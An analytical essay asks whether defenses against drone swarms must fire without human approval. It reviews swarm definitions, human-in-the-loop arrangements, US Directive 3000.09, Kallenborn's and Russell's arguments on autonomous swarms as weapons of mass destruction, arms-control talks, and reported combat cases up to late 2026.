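# Do drone swarms require defenses that fire without human approval?

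## What a drone swarm is, and what human approval of a defense means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that share information and adjust to one another's behavior in pursuit of a common goal. Militaries and universities have experimented with swarms since the 2010s, and armed forces that expect to face them must now decide how much of their defense to leave to machines. People who argue for defenses that fire without human approval usually make three claims: swarms are a grave threat, they act faster than humans can decide, and a defense therefore has to fire without waiting for approval. On the threat, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn goes as far as to class armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) as weapons of mass destruction. US Army officers responsible for air defense make the argument about speed.

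Each claim can be true even if the next one is false. A dozen armed drones could kill many people in an open-air crowd, but if nobody is defending the crowd, the speed of human decisions doesn't matter. Several hundred cheap drones without warheads might overwhelm an operator with targets but do little harm. Even if people are too slow to approve shots one at a time, the defenders might still be able to detect the attack earlier, divide it among more operators, or let one order cover a group of targets. Automatic fire wouldn't necessarily save them either, because a gun that reacts instantly still runs out of ammunition.

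### Swarms and drones en masse

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, defines a swarm as drones that share an objective and autonomously change their behavior based on what they communicate to one another. The definition doesn't depend on the number of drones or the distance between them, which may be miles. The drones can also have different roles, with some carrying weapons while others carry sensors, relay radio traffic or act as decoys. Kallenborn's early example is a US Defense Department test in January 2017, in which 103 unarmed microdrones made decisions collectively without a person steering them. Such a group can in principle "self-heal", meaning that the remaining drones rearrange themselves when some are lost.

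Drones en masse are many drones used at once that do not communicate autonomously with one another. One or more people coordinate them, either live or through a program written in advance. Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web of June 2025 is an example. Slayton (2026), in *The Pentagon says drones are not a ‘silver bullet’*, describes how the Ukrainians smuggled drones on trucks to targets deep inside Russia. Human pilots then flew them remotely. The attack was large and carefully coordinated, but it was not a swarm under Kallenborn's definition.

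A drone swarm and drones en masse can look the same from the ground. Neat formations are poor evidence of a swarm, because drone light shows usually follow a choreography that people program beforehand, and a show that does so counts as drones en masse by the study's own test. Kallenborn nevertheless illustrates swarm behavior with the thousand drones that formed the Olympic rings and a flying dove at the 2018 Winter Games. An attack from all sides isn't conclusive either, because swarming is also an old tactic, and Kallenborn mentions the Mongol horse archers of the 12th and 13th centuries as an example.

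Because human attention is limited, a mass of drones that people must direct themselves reaches its maximum size and complexity much sooner than a swarm does. A defender may be able to disrupt the communication inside a swarm or exploit weaknesses in its control algorithms. Drones en masse don't have these vulnerabilities, though they may depend on a link to an operator. Kallenborn points out that anyone can use off-the-shelf drones en masse, but getting them to coordinate by themselves is a hard technical problem, especially for groups without a state behind them.

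For a defender short of time, however, the difference may not matter much. A saturation attack is one with more simultaneous threats than a defense can handle in the time it has. Attackers need many drones to arrive together, which they can arrange as well with a timetable as with an algorithm. If true swarms turn out to be rare, that weakens the claim about AFADS much more than the claim about human reaction times.

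### Where a person fits in an engagement

Counter-drone defense, which the US military calls counter-UAS or C-UAS, consists of the sensors, command software and weapons that detect, identify and stop drones. An engagement runs roughly in this order:

1. Detect: a radar, camera or other sensor picks up an object.
2. Track: software joins successive readings into a path, with a speed and a heading.
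3. Identify: a person or a program works out whether the object is a drone at all, and if so whose.
4. Decide: a person or a program chooses whether to engage, and with what. The options may include a jammer, a gun, a missile or an interceptor drone.
5. Fire.
6. Check the result: if the target is still flying, the defense has to choose again.

Machines do most of the detecting and tracking, and few people object. The dispute is about identifying drones and deciding what to do about them. Those steps can be slow for reasons unrelated to the speed of an attack. Drone sightings over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia began in December 2023 and went on for 17 days. Firing faster would not have helped because, according to a Pentagon handbook that Slayton summarizes, the military needed more than two weeks to identify the drones and work out what to do.

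Military writers describe a person's role in this sequence as in, on, or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. With a human on the loop, the system goes from detection to firing by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system fires without anyone approving or supervising the engagement.

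"Firing without human approval" therefore covers two different arrangements. A supervisor on the loop can halt a gun that has turned toward a friendly helicopter, but only if there is enough time. If the engagement lasts a few seconds, the supervisor has to notice the mistake, understand it and act within those seconds, and the power to veto is of little use if they can't.

People also decide, before the sequence starts, where to put the weapon, which objects it may treat as targets, and when to switch it on. The Pentagon handbook makes a similar point about protection in general: by the time a drone is overhead, the most important decisions "have already been made or, as it were, missed".

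### Phalanx and the open sea

The US Navy has relied for decades on Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* explains that Phalanx's radar detects fast-approaching objects and the gun shoots at them without human permission or input. Sailors are "on the loop" when they supervise the gun and can shut it off.

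So the principle is old, and anyone who objects to every weapon that fires by itself has to object to Phalanx too. It is less clear how far the precedent extends. According to Defense One, a ship in open water could cause a catastrophe among bystanders when it shoots at something approaching it, but this is unlikely. Targets are easier to identify at sea because few harmless things head for a warship at high speed, so even a crude rule based on speed and course will usually pick out the right one. Mistakes also do less harm there, because rounds that miss mostly fall into the water.

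Neither advantage applies in a populated area. A small, slow object above a town might belong to an attacker, a hobbyist, a delivery firm or the police, or it might be one of the defender's own drones returning. Stray rounds fall on the town, and even a direct hit drops wreckage, possibly with the drone's explosive intact. An automatic weapon there needs to identify targets much more reliably than Phalanx does, even though the targets are harder to tell apart.

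Land-based defenses are nonetheless becoming more autonomous. The Marine Air Defense Integrated System, or MADIS, fits on a vehicle or a ship's deck and combines a 360-degree radar with infrared and optical sensors. It tracks threats much faster than a person can, according to Defense One, and can then jam them, launch a Stinger missile or fire a 30 mm cannon. The defense company Anduril has a $200 million contract to give it more autonomy. The three responses carry different risks for people nearby. Jamming the wrong drone can do harm, but firing the cannon could send shells into a neighborhood.

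### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The American rule on such weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The replacement was the first major update in just over ten years, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original.

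Neither version requires a person to approve every shot. Both require designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the 2023 glossary does not define. The glossary distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An operator selects the target for a semi-autonomous weapon, but the weapon may do nearly everything else, including finding, tracking and ranking potential targets and timing the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The semi-autonomous weapon is said to have a human "in the loop", and the supervised one a human "on the loop".

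Under these definitions, an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Department of Defense gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example. A general class, such as every aircraft of one model, does not qualify. The glossary does not mention drones here, but by analogy an operator could approve fire on one incoming formation with a single order, rather than one for each drone, and still be in the loop. A standing order to shoot any drone of a given type would be too general.

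Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Certain defensive uses are exempt, and the wording of the exemptions changed between the two versions:

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of attack | Attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks" | Same |
| Permitted targets | Any, except that the weapon may not select humans as targets | Materiel only |
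| Installations | Static defense of manned installations | Static defense of installations with personnel, including by networked weapons positioned elsewhere |
| Ships, vehicles and aircraft | Onboard defense of manned platforms | Onboard or networked defense of platforms with personnel aboard |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption for autonomous weapons that defend them | Exempt if an operator supervises, the targets are materiel and the defended craft are on operational deployment |
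| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel | Exempt, with no supervision condition | Same |

In the first four rows, the weapon must have a human supervisor and must serve "local defense". A gun that guards a staffed base against incoming drones fits the 2023 wording, and so does Phalanx on a crewed destroyer. An unstaffed depot does not fit the clause on installations. Soldiers on foot, away from any base or vehicle, also appear to fall outside the wording, as does any weapon that targets the people who launched the drones. Other cases are less clear because the glossary does not define "installation", "time-critical" or "saturation", and neither version of the clause deals with crewed aircraft, which are materiel but carry people.

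The same exemption covers a base beside a city and a base in a desert. This is awkward because much of the Phalanx precedent depends on empty surroundings. An exempt weapon skips the review in which senior officials must verify, among other things, that a weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. The Department of Defense still requires realistic testing and a legal review, and whoever uses the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

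American policy already allows defenses to fire without prior approval in a situation very close to the one that worries the Army. Supervised weapons at staffed sites are exempt from senior review. An unsupervised gun would need that review, but the directive does not forbid one. Automatic jamming is exempt even without a supervisor.

The 2023 exemptions may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hasty revision, and asked what would offset the risks if the revision shortened testing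 or limited commanders' and operators' judgment. The update was due on September 3, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

### From the JCO to JIATF 401

From 2020, the Army-led Joint Counter-small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Office (JCO) coordinated the Pentagon's defenses against small drones. In August 2025, Hegseth launched Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), which took over the lead role. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that a memo of September 28, 2026, made the task force the department's "synchronization point" for using counter-drone systems.

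Hegseth's recent orders also concern approval, but for buying and operating counter-drone systems rather than for firing each shot. A corrected memo of November 5 requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF 401 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The aim is to speed up permission, for which a base can wait months.

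## Kallenborn's case that autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn, who studies both drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), made his fullest case for linking the two in the 2020 study, which the US Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published. He also summarized the case for West Point's Modern War Institute. He took his question from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who had said that autonomous weapons automatically become WMD because an attacker can launch any number of them. Kallenborn concludes more narrowly that AFADS, armed swarms that both move and pick their targets by themselves, are WMD, but that drone swarms as a class are not.

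### Three tests

The term WMD has no agreed meaning. A survey by Seth Carus, on which Kallenborn relies, found 20 definitions within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, but have no test for adding new ones. Others are based on the damage caused, which would include large conventional bombs and the airliners used on September 11. The UN General Assembly's definition of 1946 includes any future weapon as destructive as the ones it names. Kallenborn rejects that too, because the toxin ricin was once used to assassinate a single man, Georgi Markov, and by that standard a handgun would also count as a WMD.

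Kallenborn finds three reasons why governments treat weapons of mass destruction separately from other weapons: they do more harm, can't spare civilians, and kill in unusual ways.

| Test | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Armed swarm whose targets people choose | AFADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of harm | Can easily cause mass casualties | Can, if large enough | Can, if large enough |
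| Ability to spare civilians | Very poor | As good as other long-range weapons | Poor with current technology |
| Method of action | Disease, poisoning, radiation | Bullets and explosions | Bullets and explosions |

AFADS therefore pass two tests and fail the third. They could still count as WMD, because radiological weapons usually do, even though by Kallenborn's account those don't easily cause mass casualties. But the special detectors and protective suits needed for chemical and nuclear weapons don't help against a bullet, so he sees no reason for the agencies that develop them to take on AFADS. He thinks agencies that work to prevent mass-casualty terrorism should. He gives no rule for how many tests a weapon has to pass, so his conclusion is a judgment about how closely AFADS resemble other WMD.

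### Whether scale is enough

Kallenborn argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass harm because its owner can always add drones. Ten thousand drones, each carrying large bombs and missiles, would meet virtually any definition of a weapon of mass destruction. In the talk *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn compared the potential harm to that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons.

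But ten thousand of almost anything with large bombs would pass the same test, as would enough artillery shells or bombers. In the Modern War Institute summary, Kallenborn replies that various factors limit conventional weapons while few limit a swarm, but he doesn't say what the factors are. He points out that 95 countries have military drones, that shops sell basic ones, and that Intel went from flying 100 drones at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018. Intel's figures show how many drones can fly together in a light show, but not how many would survive an attack. If those 2,018 drones carried bombs and each one that got through caused one casualty, about half would have to get through to reach a threshold of 1,000.

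Russell gives a better answer in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A million rifles do little without a million soldiers to fire them, but autonomous weapons don't need individual supervision, so a few people could deploy a million of them at once. Russell imagines a shipping container packed with a million small, cheap quadcopters, each able to kill one person. He admits that this is speculative. He also worries that such weapons would let a conflict grow smoothly from ten casualties to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear bomb.

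On this view, autonomy matters more than swarming because it lets an attack scale. Kallenborn accepts this when he says that any lethal autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify as a WMD. He expects large swarms to be autonomous because human attention is limited and hiring an operator for each drone would cancel the savings.

But a swarm that needs no operators still needs factories, trucks and fuel. Kallenborn (2024), in *A Plague on the Horizon*, a brief for the Observer Research Foundation in India, notes that somebody has to get 10,000 drones to the battlefield and replace the ones that are lost. Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month. Larger craft can carry the drones, but an enemy who destroys the carrier may destroy its whole load. Conventional arms face the same limits, which weakens the claim that few limits apply to swarms.

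A fully autonomous swarm with only one armed drone is technically an AFADS, but nobody would call it a weapon of mass destruction. Kallenborn responds that chemical weapons also come in trivial amounts, and suggests that governments set a threshold using a "swarm score" based on the number of armed drones and the type and size of their munitions. This is sensible, but it brings back much of the effects-based definition he had rejected.

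### Evidence from combat, and four possible roles

In 2020, Kallenborn knew of no attack by a true swarm. At best he had one example of a mass drone attack, from January 2018, when 13 drones made of plywood and tape carried bombs toward two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had destroyed or disabled them all and nobody was hurt. The Free Alawite Movement, which claimed responsibility, said the drones had destroyed a launcher for S-400 air defense missiles, worth about $400 million. Kallenborn found no independent confirmation. In his Modern War Institute summary, he gives different numbers, ten drones and one base, and warns that both sides had strong reasons to exaggerate or lie. Even if the rebels told the truth, the attack destroyed an expensive launcher but did not cause mass casualties.

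Israel used a swarm in Gaza in May 2021, which Kallenborn counts as the first use in combat. He says it located Hamas militants for follow-up attacks. In October 2024 he wrote that no other state had used a swarm in combat. His estimate of how many people a swarm could kill is therefore a projection from the swarm's size and payload.

Kallenborn also considers how well swarms would serve the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD. He rates them highest for causing mass casualties, especially among infantry in the open and crowds of civilians, neither of which has much air defense. He considers them poor strategic deterrents, because a deterrent has to be reliable and an enemy has many ways to stop or mislead a swarm. They are also usually poor for assassination, because the victim is likely to see or hear them coming and fallen drones may reveal who sent them, though a terrorist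 group that wants publicity might not mind being identified. Whether a swarm could keep an enemy out of an area depends mainly on how long its power lasts and on the weather.

Kallenborn gives swarms a low mark for deterrence because, he concedes, far more defenses exist against them than against WMD. The Drone Center at Bard College had counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market, though Kallenborn adds that nobody yet knows how well many of them work against a swarm. He cites a 2012 thesis by Loc Pham and colleagues that modeled an attack by eight drones on an American destroyer and found that about four would hit, though jamming equipment already available could reduce the number considerably.

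On Kallenborn's account, swarms come closest to being weapons of mass destruction when they attack people who have no counter-drone weapons, automatic or otherwise. A swarm that poses little threat to a warship can still do terrible harm in a crowded square.

### Whether better software would change the verdict

The second test matters more, since a long bombing campaign can also kill on a huge scale. Kallenborn argues that WMD are morally different because their users can't keep them from harming civilians. Wind carries gas and germs into neighborhoods that nobody targeted, and a nuclear blast is too big to confine. A swarm doesn't have this problem if people choose its targets.

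The software in armed fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. It has to distinguish a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow. It also has to judge the context, since a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too sick or badly wounded to be a lawful target. Communication between drones can make errors worse. In Kallenborn's example, one drone mistakes a school bus for a tank and attacks it, and the others follow.

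Unlike the wind, however, software can improve. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might one day discriminate better than soldiers. They are expendable, so they can hold their fire. They may have better sensors and can combine more information faster. They feel no fear or anger and are less prone to see what they expect. Robots that work alongside soldiers could also report abuses.

Kallenborn takes these arguments seriously but thinks several of them are premature. He argues that freedom from emotion and bias helps only once a machine has near-human judgment. He doubts that owners will make their robots much more cautious, because even an expendable robot is valuable, and he considers reporting abuses irrelevant when the robot fights independently. He does not specifically reply to the arguments about sensors and combining information, where progress seems most likely, but he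 grants that future technology may ease the problem.

Kallenborn's wording varies on whether AFADS will always be indiscriminate. In the study, he says they will be indiscriminate "in the near term". In the Modern War Institute summary, he calls them inherently so, and by 2024 he was describing swarms as potential future WMD. His evidence supports only the near-term version. That makes AFADS an unusual kind of WMD, because a good enough software update could take a swarm out of the category even if it still carried the same bombs.

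Kallenborn also expects that some states won't bother to make their swarms distinguish civilians from combatants, partly because careful checks may slow the swarm down. Others may want to kill civilians. That is a good reason to fear AFADS, but in those cases the fault lies with the people who use them and would remain even if the software were perfect.

Russell thinks that both sides have paid too much attention to accuracy. In Issues in Science and Technology he describes the likely endpoint as "cheap, selective, scalable" WMD. Selectivity is part of the danger because an attacker could program a swarm to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or every member of an ethnic group. Kallenborn also warns that visible ethnic markers could make AFADS attractive for genocide. But this is hard to reconcile with his classification of AFADS as WMD, which depends on their inability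 to tell people apart. If target recognition improved greatly, AFADS would no longer meet his second test, but Russell's argument would still hold.

### Norms, export controls and the Geneva talks

The label matters in law because the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty restrict where states may place WMD but do not define the term. Kallenborn wants the United States to declare that AFADS fall under such treaties. He also suggests extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep WMD from terrorists, to ready-made AFADS and the software behind them. And he wants a debate on whether using AFADS would justify military intervention.

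On intervention, he cites a 2012 *Washington Post* poll in which 17 percent of respondents favored US military involvement in Syria, and 63 percent favored it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. But the question named chemical weapons, and Kallenborn uses the result to argue that the weapons, not the term WMD, change people's minds. If so, calling a swarm a WMD may have little effect on public opinion.

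Enforcement would be hard because autonomy is mostly software. Inspectors could count armed drones, on the theory that very large swarms can't be under close human control, or examine the software of drones that have been shot down. In his 2024 brief, Kallenborn recommends export controls, backed by international norms to reduce demand, but notes that a thumb drive can hold the software that turns ordinary drones into a swarm. Start-ups may not know the export rules, and university researchers may not notice that their work has military uses. He expects controls to slow the spread of swarms but not stop it.

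In Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*, Kallenborn proposes regulating autonomous weapons in tiers, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules with different restrictions. A weapon's tier would depend on how likely it is to make a mistake and what the mistake would do to civilians. Russell and a group of other experts considered a simpler compromise, a ban on antipersonnel weapons below a certain size. Russell explains in *Issues in Science and Technology* that this could eliminate swarms as WMD and still let the major powers build autonomous tanks and submarines, though he would prefer a total ban.

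International rules are still a long way off. An expert group under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons finished three years of work on September 5, 2026, with a final report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes as significantly watered down. On November 21, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to work toward an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Most wanted it to be binding, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The talks aim to regulate these weapons by 2028, but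 CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel left it unclear whether the measures will be binding.

An agreement on lethal autonomous weapons could cover AFADS without classifying them as WMD. Whether it would also cover counter-drone guns depends on how negotiators define those weapons. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, and an automatic counter-drone gun fits that definition. Russell regards antimissile defenses as autonomous but not lethal, because they target missiles, not people. The same reasoning would exempt a counter-drone gun, provided it fires only at drones.

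### Kallenborn on autonomous defenses

Kallenborn is much less worried about defensive weapons than about AFADS, partly because many defensive weapons are stationary. South Korea's SGR-A1 gun turret picks its own targets, but it stands in the demilitarized zone, where few civilians go. Kallenborn imagines a similar turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which would threaten hardly anyone unless it were made mobile and could reach a research station.

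Restricting autonomous weapons to fighting other drones would also lower the risk, since in principle they would destroy only machines. But the weapons would have to distinguish crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones. Kallenborn thinks this may be easier than distinguishing soldiers from civilians, though "certainly not a trivial task". It could be the main difficulty around an airfield, where a mistake could bring down a helicopter with its crew.

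His later articles keep to this ranking. In the Brookings article, he puts turrets that defend ships against missiles in the lowest tier of risk, well below offensive weapons that use machine learning to target people. He goes further in the National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, writing that the United States probably needn't worry much about the spread of defensive systems and "might even encourage" it, to protect critical infrastructure against attacks by several drones. That argument supports letting other countries have such systems, but it leaves open who should approve their shots.

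In *Swords and Shields*, published in a Georgetown University journal, Kallenborn considers whether autonomy favors attackers or defenders. He says militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mostly for close defense, and that the need to stop swarms is already driving improvements. Defensive weapons should be cheaper because they don't have to move and their designers know the ground they will cover. He also warns that an enemy might manipulate an autonomous weapon into firing on its own side. He reaches no firm conclusion about which side autonomy favors overall.

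Kallenborn comes closest to demanding automatic fire in the Brookings article. He writes that a person takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while one German system reacts to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than a millisecond. He cites a US Army general's view that such speed may be necessary against massive swarms, and adds that giving these weapons up in a treaty would be "foolish". He is at least partly setting out the militaries' case rather than his own, since the paragraph opens by saying that militaries see great value in autonomous weapons, and the next one continues with what militaries think about error. He then asks for a debate on which weapons combine low military value with high risk to civilians. Even if "foolish" is his own judgment, opposing a treaty ban on a weapon is different from requiring it to fire without human approval.

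Kallenborn's 2024 discussion of countermeasures focuses on how to stop many drones cheaply. He sees promise in high-powered microwaves, which can disable drones over a broad area for little more than the price of electricity. But Leonidas, one such microwave system, costs about $16.5 million per platform, takes hours to set up and has a short range. Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta have also written elsewhere about how drones can adapt to defenses. Kallenborn does not list slow human approval among the obstacles.

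Kallenborn does not argue in any of these works, from the 2020 study to the 2024 brief, that defenses must fire without a person's approval. His classification could even count against some defenses that do. One defense he lists is a swarm that attacks other swarms. A fixed gun would not meet his definition of an AFADS, however quickly it fired, but the swarm's interceptors would if they carried weapons, flew themselves and chose their own targets, though they might not reach his threshold for mass harm.

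## Skeptics on how realistic the swarm threat is

People who call the swarm threat overblown may doubt that true swarms exist, that a swarm would keep working while someone jammed and shot at it, or that coordination among drones matters more than how many there are. Doubts about swarms weaken Kallenborn's case about armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS) more than the Army's case about speed, because ordinary drones can also arrive by the hundred.

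### Whether true swarms exist

Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the supposed swarms of the day were preprogrammed or remotely piloted drones that did not communicate with one another or adapt to their surroundings. The article was a reply to the many commentators who wrote that both Azerbaijan and Armenia had used swarms in their 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Verbruggen also rejects the label for a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, which used several remotely controlled aircraft, and for an Indian military demonstration, in which the drones did not interact. Verbruggen calls the 2017 American test that Kallenborn uses as an early example a "proto-swarm" at best.

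Verbruggen's explanation was mostly about physical limits. Small, cheap, disposable drones can't carry much battery, computing power, radio equipment or sensors. Communicating with a swarm takes a lot of bandwidth, and a commander has to keep track of it all. Researchers therefore worked mainly in simulations and laboratories, and simplified the task when they went outdoors. In December 2020, a US program called Golden Horde tested only two cooperating weapons, which chose their behavior from a programmed playbook and hit the wrong target.

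Some of these limits have eased in the almost six years since. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, which Robert Tollast wrote for the British defense think tank RUSI in July 2026, notes that the newest Nvidia chips process almost ten times as much data as the one that set off a wave of experiments in 2015. A 2007 study predicted that one person would never reliably control more than five vehicles, but Tollast says 100 is possible today.

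Kallenborn cited Intel's drone light shows, which grew to 2,018 drones, as evidence that swarms can scale. But Verbruggen says the light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics was not a swarm, because each drone flew a programmed pattern and ignored the rest. Tollast says the same of the Chinese light shows that people sometimes imagine as an invasion force over Taiwan.

The skeptics are right to distinguish swarms from drones flown en masse, and the difference affects how easily a group can grow. In a choreographed show, each drone follows its own path, so adding one makes little extra work for the others. If every drone in a swarm had to stay in touch with every other, 100 drones would need 4,950 links and 2,018 would need about two million. Designers can avoid most of those links by letting drones exchange data only with their neighbors, but then the group has to agree on a plan without any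 drone having all the information. Intel's shows are therefore good evidence that large numbers of drones can fly together, but hardly any evidence that they can coordinate as a swarm.

After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick (2025) wrote in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could* that they had seen "no evidence of true drone swarming, anywhere". Their standard is stricter than Kallenborn's. They require the drones to maintain a shared picture of the situation and decide jointly what to do, with no central controller and no lead drone whose loss would stop the rest. This excludes both a hundred drones under one operator and a group that follows a leader. Kallenborn's definition could include the second group if the followers adjusted to what the leader transmitted, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a swarm.

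Bates and Quick illustrate their standard with two imaginary forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, one operator directs all 500 through scripted formations, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. The Red drones divide the targets among themselves, one each, and keep doing so after jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick think American industry is building forces like Blue because the Pentagon has bought drones and neglected the software that would let them work as a unit. All 25 Army officers and civilian officials they interviewed on the subject blamed a shortage of bandwidth. Bates and Quick disagree with them, and with Verbruggen. In their view, more bandwidth would only connect the drones to a distant cloud server, but the drones need a way to keep a common picture locally.

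Bates runs Cachai, a start-up that licenses such software, and the article suggests wording for Pentagon contracts that would call for it. Its authors believe that true swarming is within reach and that whoever gets it first could overwhelm entire military systems. A seller of such software benefits if readers believe that nobody has true swarming yet and that everybody will soon need it. Observers without that interest have also failed to find full swarms in combat, which supports the claim that nobody has them yet. The prediction that swarms will be decisive rests on a thought experiment.

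### The combat record to late 2026

News reports often use "swarm" for drones that share information, drones that pick their own targets, and drones that are merely numerous. The best-known cases look quite different once these are separated:

| Case | Communication among drones | Who or what chose the target | Number of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian missions with Swarmer software, from about 2024 | Yes | People set the area and authorized the attack; the drones settled which one struck and when | Usually 3, at most 8 |
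| Test near Chasiv Yar, about mid-2024 | None reported | The drones, according to one developer | 10 |
| Operation Spider's Web, June 2025 | None reported | People, with possible help from software in the final approach | 117 |
| Loss of a US F-15E over Iran, April 2026 | Unclear | People; drones reportedly tracked the jet | Unknown |
| Strike on Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | None; no radio signals | A person chose the site, and the drone probably chose what to hit there | About 6 |

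Only the Swarmer missions provide good evidence of drones coordinating in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported on them in September 2025, in an article that also appeared as To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. An officer told the Journal that his unit had used software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, more than a hundred times. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the three drones then determine among themselves which bomber drops its load and when. The mission takes a crew of three instead of nine. Swarmer had tested groups of up to 25 drones.

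These Ukrainian groups are tiny, but they meet Kallenborn's definition, and he told the Journal that until then swarms had been "more prophecy than reality". They probably don't meet Bates and Quick's definition, because the bombers follow a reconnaissance drone's route, which makes that drone look like a leader. Israel's military seems not to have discussed swarming since it used a swarm in Gaza in 2021, so some drone experts suspect technical problems.

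It is harder to say how common such missions are. Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, cites more than 70,000 operations in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025). That figure comes from the company itself and doesn't separate missions in which drones coordinated from other uses of the software. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls swarms a "battlefield staple", a much stronger claim than one officer's hundred missions can support.

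Accounts also differ on what the human decides. According to the Journal, an operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they spot an enemy position. DeepLearning.AI says the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can call off the mission. That operator approves particular targets, while the one the Journal describes may be approving in advance an attack on whatever the drones find. Swarmer says only that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger.

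Ten months after the Journal's report, Tollast judged that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He describes current technology as "single operator, multi-platform", meaning that one person runs many vehicles with the help of software. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes such a system, which carries cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control of each drone for the last few minutes. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems, but Fink co-founded Swarmer. Their claim and Tollast's can both be true if Ukraine is using small coordinated teams but not large ones.

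Operation Spider's Web was far larger and much less autonomous. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* explains that pilots controlled the 117 drones over Russian mobile phone networks, while an autopilot kept them stable. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes Ukraine's security service as saying that some drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route to a designated target. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an autonomous strike. Even if some did, each was completing its own assigned task. Ukrainian sources said more than 40 aircraft were hit, while Janes could establish 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged.

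According to a report published on June 10, 2026, ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar two years earlier, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some, possibly without a person approving the targets. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially has no such weapons. The article calls the ten drones a small swarm, but nothing in the account suggests that they coordinated after cutting the link.

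The evidence for the other case is better. On July 6, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage and found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. They said the drone's code showed what kinds of objects it had been trained to attack. They believe an operator sent it to the gas station and the drone then selected a target there, such as a propane tank. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones. If the experts are right, about six drones attacked together with a good deal of autonomy but no way to communicate, which makes them autonomous weapons but not a swarm.

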